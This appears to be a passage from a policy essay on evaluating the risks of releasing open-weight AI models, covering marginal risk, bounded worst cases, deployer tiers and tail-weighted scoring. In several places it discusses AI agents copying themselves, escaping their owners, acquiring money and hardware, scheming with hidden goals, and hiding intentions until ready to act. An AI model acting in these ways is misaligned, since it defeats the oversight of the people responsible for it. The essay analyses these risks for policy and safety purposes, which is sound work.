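Defenders of computer networks would lose as well. Programmers use fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws, and that anyone can download them. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools for open-source software. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with signatories including Mozilla and Hugging Face, concludes that defenders need models comparable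 to their attackers'. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* cites an accidental attack on Hugging Face as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

All this evidence concerns human attackers, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to work against misaligned agents, because an agent trying to break into a server must get past the same security measures as a criminal. Defenders may not gain more than attackers, however. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender must guard against all of them, and cites an early poll of experts that leaned towards attackers gaining more, at least in the short term. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition.

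Without open weights, some users would lose privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can keep patient records on site, but to use a hosted model, it would have to send them to another company. Downloaded models also work where the internet is unreliable, and communities can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect. These users are among the least likely to let an agent run uncontrolled, yet a judgment based on the worst deployer gives their interests no weight.

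The remaining drawback is concentrated power. If most applications rely on a few models, a flaw in one of them exposes everyone who uses it, much as Windows users around the world were exposed to worms in the 2000s. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access to advanced models could leave control with a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from better security. In *Mozilla President* (2026), Mark Surman says that who controls the infrastructure behind AI matters more than what AI can do. Lambert also thinks nobody should have to rely on one private company to judge the security of the world's essential infrastructure. Several of these advocates have a commercial interest in openness. Nvidia, for example, sells the processors people use to run open models.

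Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restrictions on release burden the companies that make a tool instead of the people who do harm with it. They expect such restrictions to escalate, because rivals keep catching up and a government would have to control more and more research to keep them effective. They compare this with US encryption policy. The government restricted exports of encryption software, demanded a way into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. It later retreated, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption software cannot act on its own, so the comparison is better evidence about the drawbacks of restrictions than about the danger of unattended agents.

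Toner agrees that trying to stop the spread of AI is the wrong approach but thinks that supporters of open models end their argument too early. If restrictions would fail, someone still has to deal with the danger. A model that fails a worst-case test may still be available to some people. Tse and colleagues describe arrangements, such as access for vetted researchers, that preserve many of the benefits.

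Narayanan and Kapoor favour promoting open models because they view AI as a normal technology, but they accept that doing so could make a superintelligent system harder to control if that view is wrong. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They advise promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course. Even if a government then stops new releases, it cannot recall the models already released.

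### Sunstein's objection to precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against using precaution as a general rule. The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and calls for regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, comes close to this. Sunstein rejects the strong form because "it leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both.

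A rule against any step that might lead to catastrophe cannot guide a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because it forbids both choices. Publishing the model might put a dangerous agent into careless hands. Withholding it might deprive hospitals of a tool that could find the flaws such an agent would exploit, or help a few companies gain control that nobody can later reverse.

Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give more weight to the damage a new technology might do than to the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. An evaluator who imagines a well-funded group with hundreds of processors and never asks how many such groups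 exist is making this mistake. Sunstein calls it system neglect when people overlook the wider effects of a regulation, such as what users will turn to when they cannot get the model.

He does support some precautions. He thinks people are sensible to buy smoke alarms and governments are right to spend money preventing unlikely terrorist attacks. Three years later, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. One of his reasons was that politicians delay when the costs of acting are immediate and the benefits come much later. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a version of this idea, his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, to justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

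Both sides can therefore cite Sunstein. His objection is decisive against a policy of refusing every release that could conceivably end in disaster. It is weaker against the worst-case default, which is an assumption about deployers and need not determine the release decision. An evaluator can assume the worst deployer, estimate the harm, and weigh it against the harm of withholding the model. But this comparison requires knowing how likely each harm is, which depends partly on how many such deployers there are.

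### Estimates without data, and estimates that suit the developer

An evaluator needs to know the size of each group of deployers to weight it accordingly, but these sizes are hard to measure when a model is openly released. Casper and colleagues list getting better information about how people use open models as one of the field's unsolved technical problems. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models and monitoring the modified versions that appear on public sites. Neither method would detect an agent running on a private machine, a gap that Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

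Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments only partly support assuming a realistic range of deployers. They complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database depends on what journalists report. They also reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk. An insurer can price a policy from records of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable, and their figures often differ by orders of magnitude. This undermines the expected-harm argument for the worst-case default, but it equally undermines a weighted count of deployers, at least where the harm is catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into defences that work whatever the odds.

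Very rough estimates of each group's size are sometimes enough. Nobody in the invented population could make the weakest model in the table dangerous, so doubling or halving each group would not change the result for that model. The estimates matter for the stronger models, where a developer also has the most to gain from a favourable estimate.

Small changes in assumptions can change the estimate a lot. In the earlier example of a thousand hobbyists, the evaluator expected about 12 stray copies. Suppose the developer instead assumes 300 hobbyists, a daily chance of 1 in 3,000 that an agent tries to copy itself, and owners who check on their agents after two weeks. Each assumption is defensible, but together they reduce the expected number to about 0.4. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related temptation in tests for misuse. A developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may have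 to admit that its model is dangerous, so it is "much better for them to not find out in the first place". Narayanan and Kapoor would have outsiders run these tests, though they warn that the outsiders' funders have interests too.

The worst-case default is harder to manipulate in this way because testers have fewer numbers to choose, but they can still stop training a model before it becomes dangerous and call the result the worst case. Companies that sell hosted models also gain when evaluators assume the worst about open ones. Krikorian remarks that people began making the loudest safety arguments at about the time cheap models began to threaten those companies' business, although he does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

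Waiting for better data has its own dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demands for evidence before regulation can delay even the transparency rules that would help produce it. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Autonomy adds a further difficulty because a sufficiently intelligent AI adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to act, which *Open Questions On Open Weights* illustrates with Japan's preparations for the attack on Pearl Harbor. Less capable agents would probably give themselves away sooner, so the absence of incidents so far is more informative about them.

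A random sample is likely to miss the rare disaster, which is a good reason not to judge a model by its average user. But a realistic range includes unusual deployers in their true numbers, so an estimate that left out the 100 people who add 60 to a model's score would be bad. The number of such people is also the hardest to establish. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, ten times as many people could make the middle model dangerous, and a survey of ordinary users would hardly show the difference.

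## The case for judging only the risk a release adds

An evaluator may not need to count the most dangerous deployers if they could do as much harm without the new model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a method. They ask how much risk an open model adds to what existing technology, closed models or another reference point already make possible, which they call the marginal risk. Kapoor and Narayanan later criticised worst-case testing.

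### The same deployer in two worlds

Marginal risk is a difference between two amounts of expected harm:

marginal risk = (harm expected if the developer publishes) - (harm expected if it does not)

The deployer can be as skilled, rich and reckless as the evaluator likes, provided the same deployer appears in both terms. Take a well-funded group that wants to set an agent loose and would cause $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. With models it can already download, its chance of success this year is 4%, and the new model would raise that to 5%. An evaluator who looks at the new model alone sees an expected loss of $50 million, but the release adds only $10 million. If the existing models gave the group a 0.1% chance, the release would add $49 million, although neither the group nor the new model has changed. (These figures are invented.)

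The most capable deployers may then matter less than people of middling ability. In the earlier example, an agent became dangerous once the model's score and the deployer's contribution reached 100, and the two most capable groups of deployers were 9,900 people who added 30 points and 100 who added 60. If the best model already available scores 50 and a developer publishes one that scores 80, the 9,900 can make a dangerous agent for the first time, while the top 100 could already do so with the older model. Real experts would probably do somewhat more damage with a better model, so their share of the added risk would not be zero. But if evaluators assume a deployer with unlimited resources, every model fails a test of total risk, and every model passes a test of marginal risk because such a deployer gains nothing from any release.

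The evaluator still has to estimate who will deploy the model, because a release can change that. In another earlier example, a thousand hobbyists produced about 12 stray copies. If the same people would have produced 10 with an older model, the release adds 2. If the new model is also cheap enough to attract 2,000 more hobbyists, the total rises to 36 and the release adds 26.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The evaluator identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could offset that addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, and email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Fine-tuning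 image models to make sexual pictures of particular people, however, was a new danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied their steps to seven published analyses and found no evidence of added risk in four of them, including those on cybersecurity and biosecurity. They consider these analyses incomplete but say the missing evidence does not make them wrong.

All seven concern human misuse, and a footnote sets aside AI takeover as speculative. Applying the method to autonomy therefore extends it. The existing risk would be whatever agents can already do unsupervised, and the existing defences would include cloud companies closing unpaid accounts.

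### Whether open release adds to loss of control

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 leaves out loss of control on grounds of marginal risk, but Tse and colleagues promise to add it if evidence appears that open release makes it worse.

This exclusion fits poorly with other parts of the framework. The framework adopts a companion document's list of red lines, which are outcomes a developer must never allow, and loss of control is one of them. A developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, so the framework calls for stopping a release over loss of control without analysing how that danger relates to open weights. Tse and colleagues also list misalignment among the possible sources of harm, and write that open-weight models widen the range of sources in every category they list.

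Their position is still a defensible summary of the evidence. Casper and colleagues, who worry more about open weights, also say it is unclear how much risk these models will add compared with closed ones. There are plausible reasons to expect some added risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* points out that once a sufficiently advanced model's weights are public, nobody can consistently apply most of the measures people would want against an AI takeover.

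*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues instead that, since nobody yet knows how to align AI, hobbyists would not be ruining a situation that the big companies had under control. If hosted agents are about as likely to escape as downloaded ones, open release adds little risk. But the added risk is then small only because the risk from hosted models is already large, which would do little to reassure anyone deciding how careful to be overall.

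### Loss of control as a laboratories' problem

Many researchers who study loss of control have worried less about open models than about closed models at leading laboratories. The best closed models are ahead, so dangerous behaviour should appear in them first. The laboratories would then report it, and developers or governments could prevent the release of open models with the same abilities. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months. If the closed models were aligned, they could use that time to warn people, prepare and plan, and the essay predicts that defence would have the advantage even afterwards.

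Something like this has happened with hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), these results prompted international warnings to prepare. This evidence concerns a skill that people could misuse and that testers know how to score.

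Critics doubt that the same sequence would follow a loss-of-control scare. Laboratories have become more secretive and more commercial, and might say nothing. In early 2025 even Anthropic's safety policy, probably the strongest in this respect, required only public summaries of evaluations for deployed models, which left out models still in development. A laboratory that wanted to be open might also not know what to report, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a serious control risk. Late in 2024 researchers published evidence that leading models could scheme, that is, pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Specialists disagreed about whether it mattered, and policymakers hardly reacted.

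A warning would also have to change what other developers do. Some are strongly committed to openness, and only one of them has to publish. Governments have not promised to intervene. Technology companies strongly resisted California's SB 1047, a bill with fairly modest provisions on open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. Zhang finds that government bodies recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Any restriction would probably have to apply worldwide, and governments would have to negotiate it before open models caught up.

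These objections are strong against the idea that the lead will protect people automatically. They are weaker as evidence that open models add much to the danger, partly because weights do not come with computing power. Generating instructions for a weapon takes almost no computing, so a malicious amateur with the weights has nearly everything an AI can contribute. But an agent would need ten thousand times the hardware to run ten thousand copies of itself, and large companies control most of that hardware. Open release should therefore add less to autonomy risks that depend on scale than to this kind of human misuse, though an agent that could earn or steal money might rent the hardware it needs.

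Well-supervised AI systems can find and stop stray agents. As long as they are better or far more numerous than those agents, they can also fix the flaws the agents would exploit and compete with them for money and computing power.

### How far behind open models are

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, measures the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with that score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Counted to 3 December, the lag was 93 days, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

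Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index restricted to hacking. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them in simulated company networks. Mozilla used data on how long a task an agent can complete, the closest of these measures to autonomy.

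| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

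AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it has narrowed for hacking. The longer figure for GLM-5.2 comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but in the long attack it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. If that pattern holds for other work, open models are further behind at acting alone for long periods than at answering questions. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence.

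The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how far open models lag in unfamiliar situations. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release, as Raschka notes, which would give them a further lead that outsiders cannot measure.

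A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* put an earlier Kimi model about six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now". Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. When Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of all tasks that take a person 12 hours, open models would have had the same success rate on tasks that take about seven. Mozilla also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though one strong closed release could restore the gap.

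The lag behind the best closed models is longer for careless deployers, because few of them can run the largest open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match the best closed ones within a year. A hobbyist's agent may therefore be up to a year behind, compared with perhaps three to seven months for a well-funded group's.

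Even a long lead helps little if defenders don't act on it. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. People had directed the model to do this, but an agent acting alone could exploit the same delay. The lead may also not last. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* warns that open models may become much riskier if the leading laboratories slow down for safety. If the developers of open models then kept their pace, they would close the gap that was meant to give everyone time.

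### Greenblatt's estimate

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The next month, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated both the harms and the benefits of publishing the weights of models that could do this. He estimated that publication would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody published such weights and hosted models had good safeguards. The deaths would come from human misuse, mainly by amateurs making bioweapons.

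This figure is an average dominated by rare disasters. Greenblatt thought that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of his 100,000 must come from a higher chance or from deadlier pandemics. In the great majority of years, there would be no extra pandemic. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post, calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics kill an average of about 2.4 million people a year, adjusted for today's population. Greenblatt's figure would increase that by about 4%.

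At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were worth that much. He still thought release would probably do more good than harm, because it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Researchers outside the companies could study and retrain the models freely, and the public would see what AI could do. He put the chance of takeover at roughly 30% and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

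With stakes that large, a tiny effect on the risk of takeover determines whether open release saves lives overall. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. If five years of open release killed 500,000 people, it would have to reduce those expected deaths by about 0.03% to offset the loss. If it increased them by 0.03% instead, the total loss would double. Nobody can measure an effect of that size, and Greenblatt said he was not fully justifying his belief about its direction. He called the trade "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and would neither campaign for such releases nor advise people worried about takeover to campaign against them. He also thought the benefit would shrink substantially if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

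Greenblatt's conclusion changes for more capable models. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or could replicate themselves and adapt to new circumstances without help. He did not expect many companies or governments to want to publish such models, but acknowledged that they might underestimate what a model could do, or have commercial reasons to publish it anyway.

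Greenblatt does not appear to have revised these figures since, but open models have improved. Claude Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch AI's general index, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. The index does not measure help with bioweapons, but a developer that now releases an open model at the level of Opus 4 is very unlikely to add the 100,000 deaths he estimated, because people can already download a better model. His higher thresholds now matter more, and experiments on replication are directly relevant to one of them.

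### Small increases that accumulate

Tse and colleagues, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable. For example, a rule might allow any release that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by no more than a tenth of its current level. If that chance started at 0.1%, 24 successive releases could each comply with the rule and together raise it to about 1%. Three companies each publishing four models a year would reach 24 releases in two years.

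The obvious remedy, measuring every release against a fixed date instead of the latest model, holds each developer responsible for what its rivals have already published. The company with the 25th model might have to withhold it even though doing so would make almost nobody safer. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release, but they don't say how developers should divide the responsibility.

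Counting expected releases causes a related problem. If a developer expects a rival to release an equivalent model in four months, it can argue that its own release adds only four months of risk. The rival can make the same argument. Each may be right about its own decision, but both would then release models that neither would have released without expecting the other to do so.

### Disputed baselines

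The risk a release adds depends on what the evaluator compares it with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues allow a comparison with the present state of the world or with a hosted release, but insist that a comparison with a hosted release should account for how often its safeguards fail. Greenblatt assumed that the safeguards would work well. Suppose an agent has a 7% chance of causing serious damage if it runs on the new open-weight model, 6% on a hosted model with poor safeguards, 4% on the best open-weight model already available and 1% on a hosted model with good safeguards. The release then adds 1, 3 or 6 percentage points, depending on the comparison, and its developer has an incentive to choose the one that gives the smallest increase.

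Zhang notes that marginal risk is central to many analyses, but that the shared baselines they need are often hard to establish. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not compare models with baselines systematically. Some developers do, including OpenAI, which tested gpt-oss against other open and closed models. Thinking Machines Lab considered the readiness of the wider ecosystem when it assessed Inkling.

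Methods discovered after release can also make the comparison outdated, and an evaluator would have to predict how much those methods would improve both the new model and the older ones.

### The first model over a line

If no available model can replicate itself, there is almost no existing risk to subtract, so the marginal risk of the first model that can is about equal to its total risk. The evaluator still has to decide which deployer to assume. Marginal risk is most helpful for judging the fifth or tenth model with a given ability, when the weights of the earlier ones can no longer be recalled.

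Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. They ask for standard evaluations of releases that equal those models and accept lighter checks for releases well below them. This makes sense for misuse if criminals can get much the same help from a hosted model. It makes less sense for autonomous replication, because an agent on a hosted model would have to steal its own weights before it could run elsewhere. Suppose closed models gain the ability to replicate and an open-weight model follows a year later. By then, the open-weight model may be far enough below the best closed models to qualify for the lighter checks, even though it would be the first model with this ability that anyone could download. For this threat, evaluators should compare a new release with other open-weight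 models.

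## Middle courses: bounded, tiered and weighted deployers

Even evaluators who count only the risk a release adds must specify who will run the model. Several rules fall between assuming the worst deployer and trying to count the real ones. Evaluators can limit how bad a deployer they assume, sort deployers into tiers, give extra weight to rare and dangerous ones, or base the verdict on how well the model's surroundings could cope with the risk.

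### A worst case with limits

A bounded worst case is the most dangerous deployer within stated limits of money, skill and time. The evaluator writes down the limits, gives a test team the same resources, and fails the model if the team can get it to act dangerously. Zhang quotes a 2024 policy from the AI company Magic that comes close to this for human hackers, describing a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. OpenAI also assumed an adversary with limited resources when it tested gpt-oss. For an autonomy test, the limits might be $10,000, one month and the skill to fine-tune a model on a single machine. The evaluator should still assume that nobody is watching the agent, because leaving it unwatched costs nothing.

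British emergency planners have used a similar rule for years. The National Risk Register describes each danger to the country as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defined the term almost identically for the 2023 edition. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also told officials to base each scenario on suitable background information. Officials then estimate the scenario's likelihood and the harm it would do, and panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the result.

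A scenario can meet this definition and still be fairly likely. The 2026 register gives a 5–25% chance, over five years, of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. It assesses malicious threats over only two years because they change faster. Published weights remain available indefinitely, so neither period suits them. If a model created a 5% chance of disaster every two years and nothing else changed, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 23%.

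The limits need a factual basis. Zhang bases his financial levels partly on what human attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A similar record for unattended agents would have to come from their owners, and few owners are likely to keep one. An agent might also earn or steal money beyond its budget, which an evaluator would miss by stopping the test when the first $10,000 ran out. Limiting the agent's starting money and then letting it run makes more sense.

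A single scenario can also leave out the disaster that happens. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, British planners had two scenarios for infectious disease before 2020. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people, and an outbreak of a new disease, modelled on the SARS coronavirus of 2002–2003, killed 200. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus but spread on the scale of the influenza scenario. The planners had not prepared for that combination, which the Inquiry concluded they could have foreseen. An evaluator of AI agents could make the same mistake by testing a skilled team that watches its agent and a novice who has only the original model. Neither test would cover a novice who downloads the team's modified version and runs it unattended.

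The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the office responsible for the risk assessments, had told it that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken more resources than her office had. Evaluators of AI models face the same difficulty. Running 20 month-long tests for each of five deployers takes 100 months of agent time.

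The people who set the limits may also choose ones that suit them. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* objects that somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and says that officials chose the influenza scenario according to what the National Health Service could reasonably plan for. Courts have a similar difficulty deciding what harm is "reasonably foreseeable". Suppose an agent is run 20 times at each of three budgets, and sets up a working copy of itself in no runs with $1,000, one with $10,000 and nine with $100,000. A developer that wanted to publish the model would prefer the $1,000 limit, while a competitor selling hosted models would prefer the $100,000 one. Small budgets are also a common weakness of real tests. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could use more computing. The best protection is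 to publish the results for all three budgets, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the limit.

### Tiers of deployer

Instead of settling on one deployer, an evaluator can test several. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers:

- Ordinary users run the model as they find it, perhaps with a published trick for getting past its refusals.
- Skilled developers fine-tune it on a single machine with freely available tools.
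- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build the software around an agent.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of the model's own developer.

The evaluator gives testers the tools of each tier in turn and records where the model first becomes dangerous.

The result helps in choosing a remedy. If an agent tries to copy itself when an ordinary user runs the unaltered weights, the developer can improve its training or default settings before release. If it tries only after a well-resourced actor has retrained it, better defaults won't help, but far fewer people could cause the problem.

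Ordinary users can download versions of a model that experts have modified, so a test in which they use only the original may soon be out of date, as it would have been for GLM-5.3-flash. The evaluator could instead have a professional team remove the safeguards and train the model to persist, then give the result to someone with one machine and no special skill.

Zhang's taxonomy is more detailed. It has six attributes, five with five levels and one with four. The evaluator picks a level for each attribute, or a range if unsure, and designs the test to match. Testers would try to get past the model's refusals with prompts if the attacker can only write prompts, and would also fine-tune the model if the attacker is an expert. Zhang designed the taxonomy to describe people who want to use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so only some of it applies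 to an AI agent acting on its own.

| Attribute | For a human attacker | For an agent's starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | From writing prompts to inventing new methods | Carries over: decides which version of the model runs and how good its software is |
| Prior domain knowledge | What the attacker knows about pathogens or hacking, for example | Mostly drops out, unless the deployer passes it on in instructions |
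| Organisational capacity | From one person to an institution of 100 or more | Carries over in part: more staff could watch the agent, or run more agents |
| Operational infrastructure | From public resources to large private facilities | Carries over: tools, access and processors |
| Financial capacity | From under $1,000 to over $10 million | Carries over: what the agent can spend |
| Time horizon | From under a day to over six months | Carries over as the time the agent is left running |
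| Supervision | Not included | Must be added |

One of Zhang's examples shows why supervision matters. He describes a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for several months with less than $1,000, can run a model on their own equipment, and has access to a university laboratory. The hobbyist whose agent spent six weeks trying to earn money would rank the same on technical sophistication, organisation and time, and on money if the payment card had a low limit, but lower on knowledge and infrastructure. Zhang's measures therefore rate the hobbyist as less dangerous, which is right for weapons. But if the researcher reads everything the model does and the hobbyist reads nothing, the hobbyist's agent has more opportunity to escape.

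A supervision scale could range from a person approving every action, through daily and weekly checks, to nobody monitoring the agent. It should record separately whether anyone can stop the agent, because the person reading its logs may have no way to shut it down. Zhang's account of infrastructure already covers part of this by distinguishing equipment owned by an attacker from equipment owned by an intermediary. A company that rents out a server can switch it off even if the deployer has forgotten about it.

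Zhang's evidence on time also gives a rough idea of how long unwanted activity can go unnoticed. In the intrusions the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers had spent a median of 14 days in the victim's network before anyone detected them, and about one in eight had been there for more than six months. These attackers were hiding from their victims, and a deployer who knows that an agent is running should find it easier to check. Still, it is optimistic for an evaluator to assume that companies will notice a stray agent within a day.

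Time and money also determine how many times an agent can try. If it has a 3% chance of copying itself on each independent attempt, it has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 95% chance in 100. An agent left running for weeks may make 100 attempts without anyone deciding that it should. Zhang points out that company policies seldom specify how many attempts their assumed attacker could make.

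The main weakness of such detailed profiles is that there are too many to test. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, and a five-level supervision scale would raise that to 62,500. Evaluators can test perhaps a dozen, and the dangerous combination may be among the rest. Having so many profiles also makes the method easy to abuse, because a developer can test several and then claim that the one with safe results was its main concern all along. Zhang proposes that companies register dated profiles publicly before the results are known, and that outside auditors check whether the tests matched them. That would stop a developer from changing its profile afterwards, but the developer could still register an undemanding one.

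### Extra weight for the tail

Tiers show which deployers could cause harm but not how much each group adds to the total. For that, the evaluator has to estimate the size of each group and its chance of causing an incident. Suppose that people run 100,000 deployments of a model, and that an incident means an agent escaping its owner's control and doing serious damage. (The figures are invented.)

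| Group | Deployments | Yearly chance of an incident, each | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.009 |
| Careless | 9,990 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Reckless | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

Careless and reckless deployers contribute equally to the expected number of incidents, although there are about a thousand times as many careless deployments. Careful deployers make up 90% of the population but contribute about 4% of the expected incidents. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 19%.

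An evaluator could summarise this population in three ways. The mean yearly chance across all deployments is about 2 in a million. The highest chance for any single deployment is 1 in 100, but only ten deployments are that risky. The average for the worst 1% falls between these two figures. Those 1,000 deployments are the 10 reckless ones and 990 careless ones, and their average chance is about 1.1 in 10,000. Banks use a similar average, called expected shortfall, to judge how much they could lose on their worst days.

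To give the tail extra weight, the evaluator can combine two of these figures:

score = (1 - w) × mean + w × average of the worst 1%

As w rises from 0 to 1, the score shifts from the mean alone to the tail alone. At 0.1 the score is about 13 in a million, six times the mean. The extra weight needs a justification, because the mean already includes every reckless deployer. If reckless deployers would cause larger incidents, it is clearer to multiply by the size of the incident. For example, if their incidents did ten times as much damage as any others, they would account for about 90% of expected harm without any extra weight. A better reason for the extra weight is that people who estimate rare risks from ordinary experience may underestimate them.

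Evaluators are unlikely to know whether there are 10 reckless deployers or 100. The next table varies the number of reckless deployers by a factor of ten in each direction, adjusting the number of careless deployers to keep the total at 100,000.

| | 1 reckless | 10 reckless | 100 reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents a year | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 11% | 19% | 67% |
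| Reckless deployers' share of expected incidents | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| Mean deployment | 1.2 in a million | 2.1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| Average of the worst 1% | 20 in a million | 110 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Single worst deployment | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The number of reckless deployers also changes what the developer should do. Suppose that safer default settings would halve the danger from careless deployers, but reckless ones would switch them off. With one reckless deployer, the new settings would prevent about 42% of expected incidents, and the developer should clearly add them and perhaps then publish. With 100, they would prevent less than 5%, and the decision to publish would depend almost entirely on the reckless deployers, whom the developer cannot influence.

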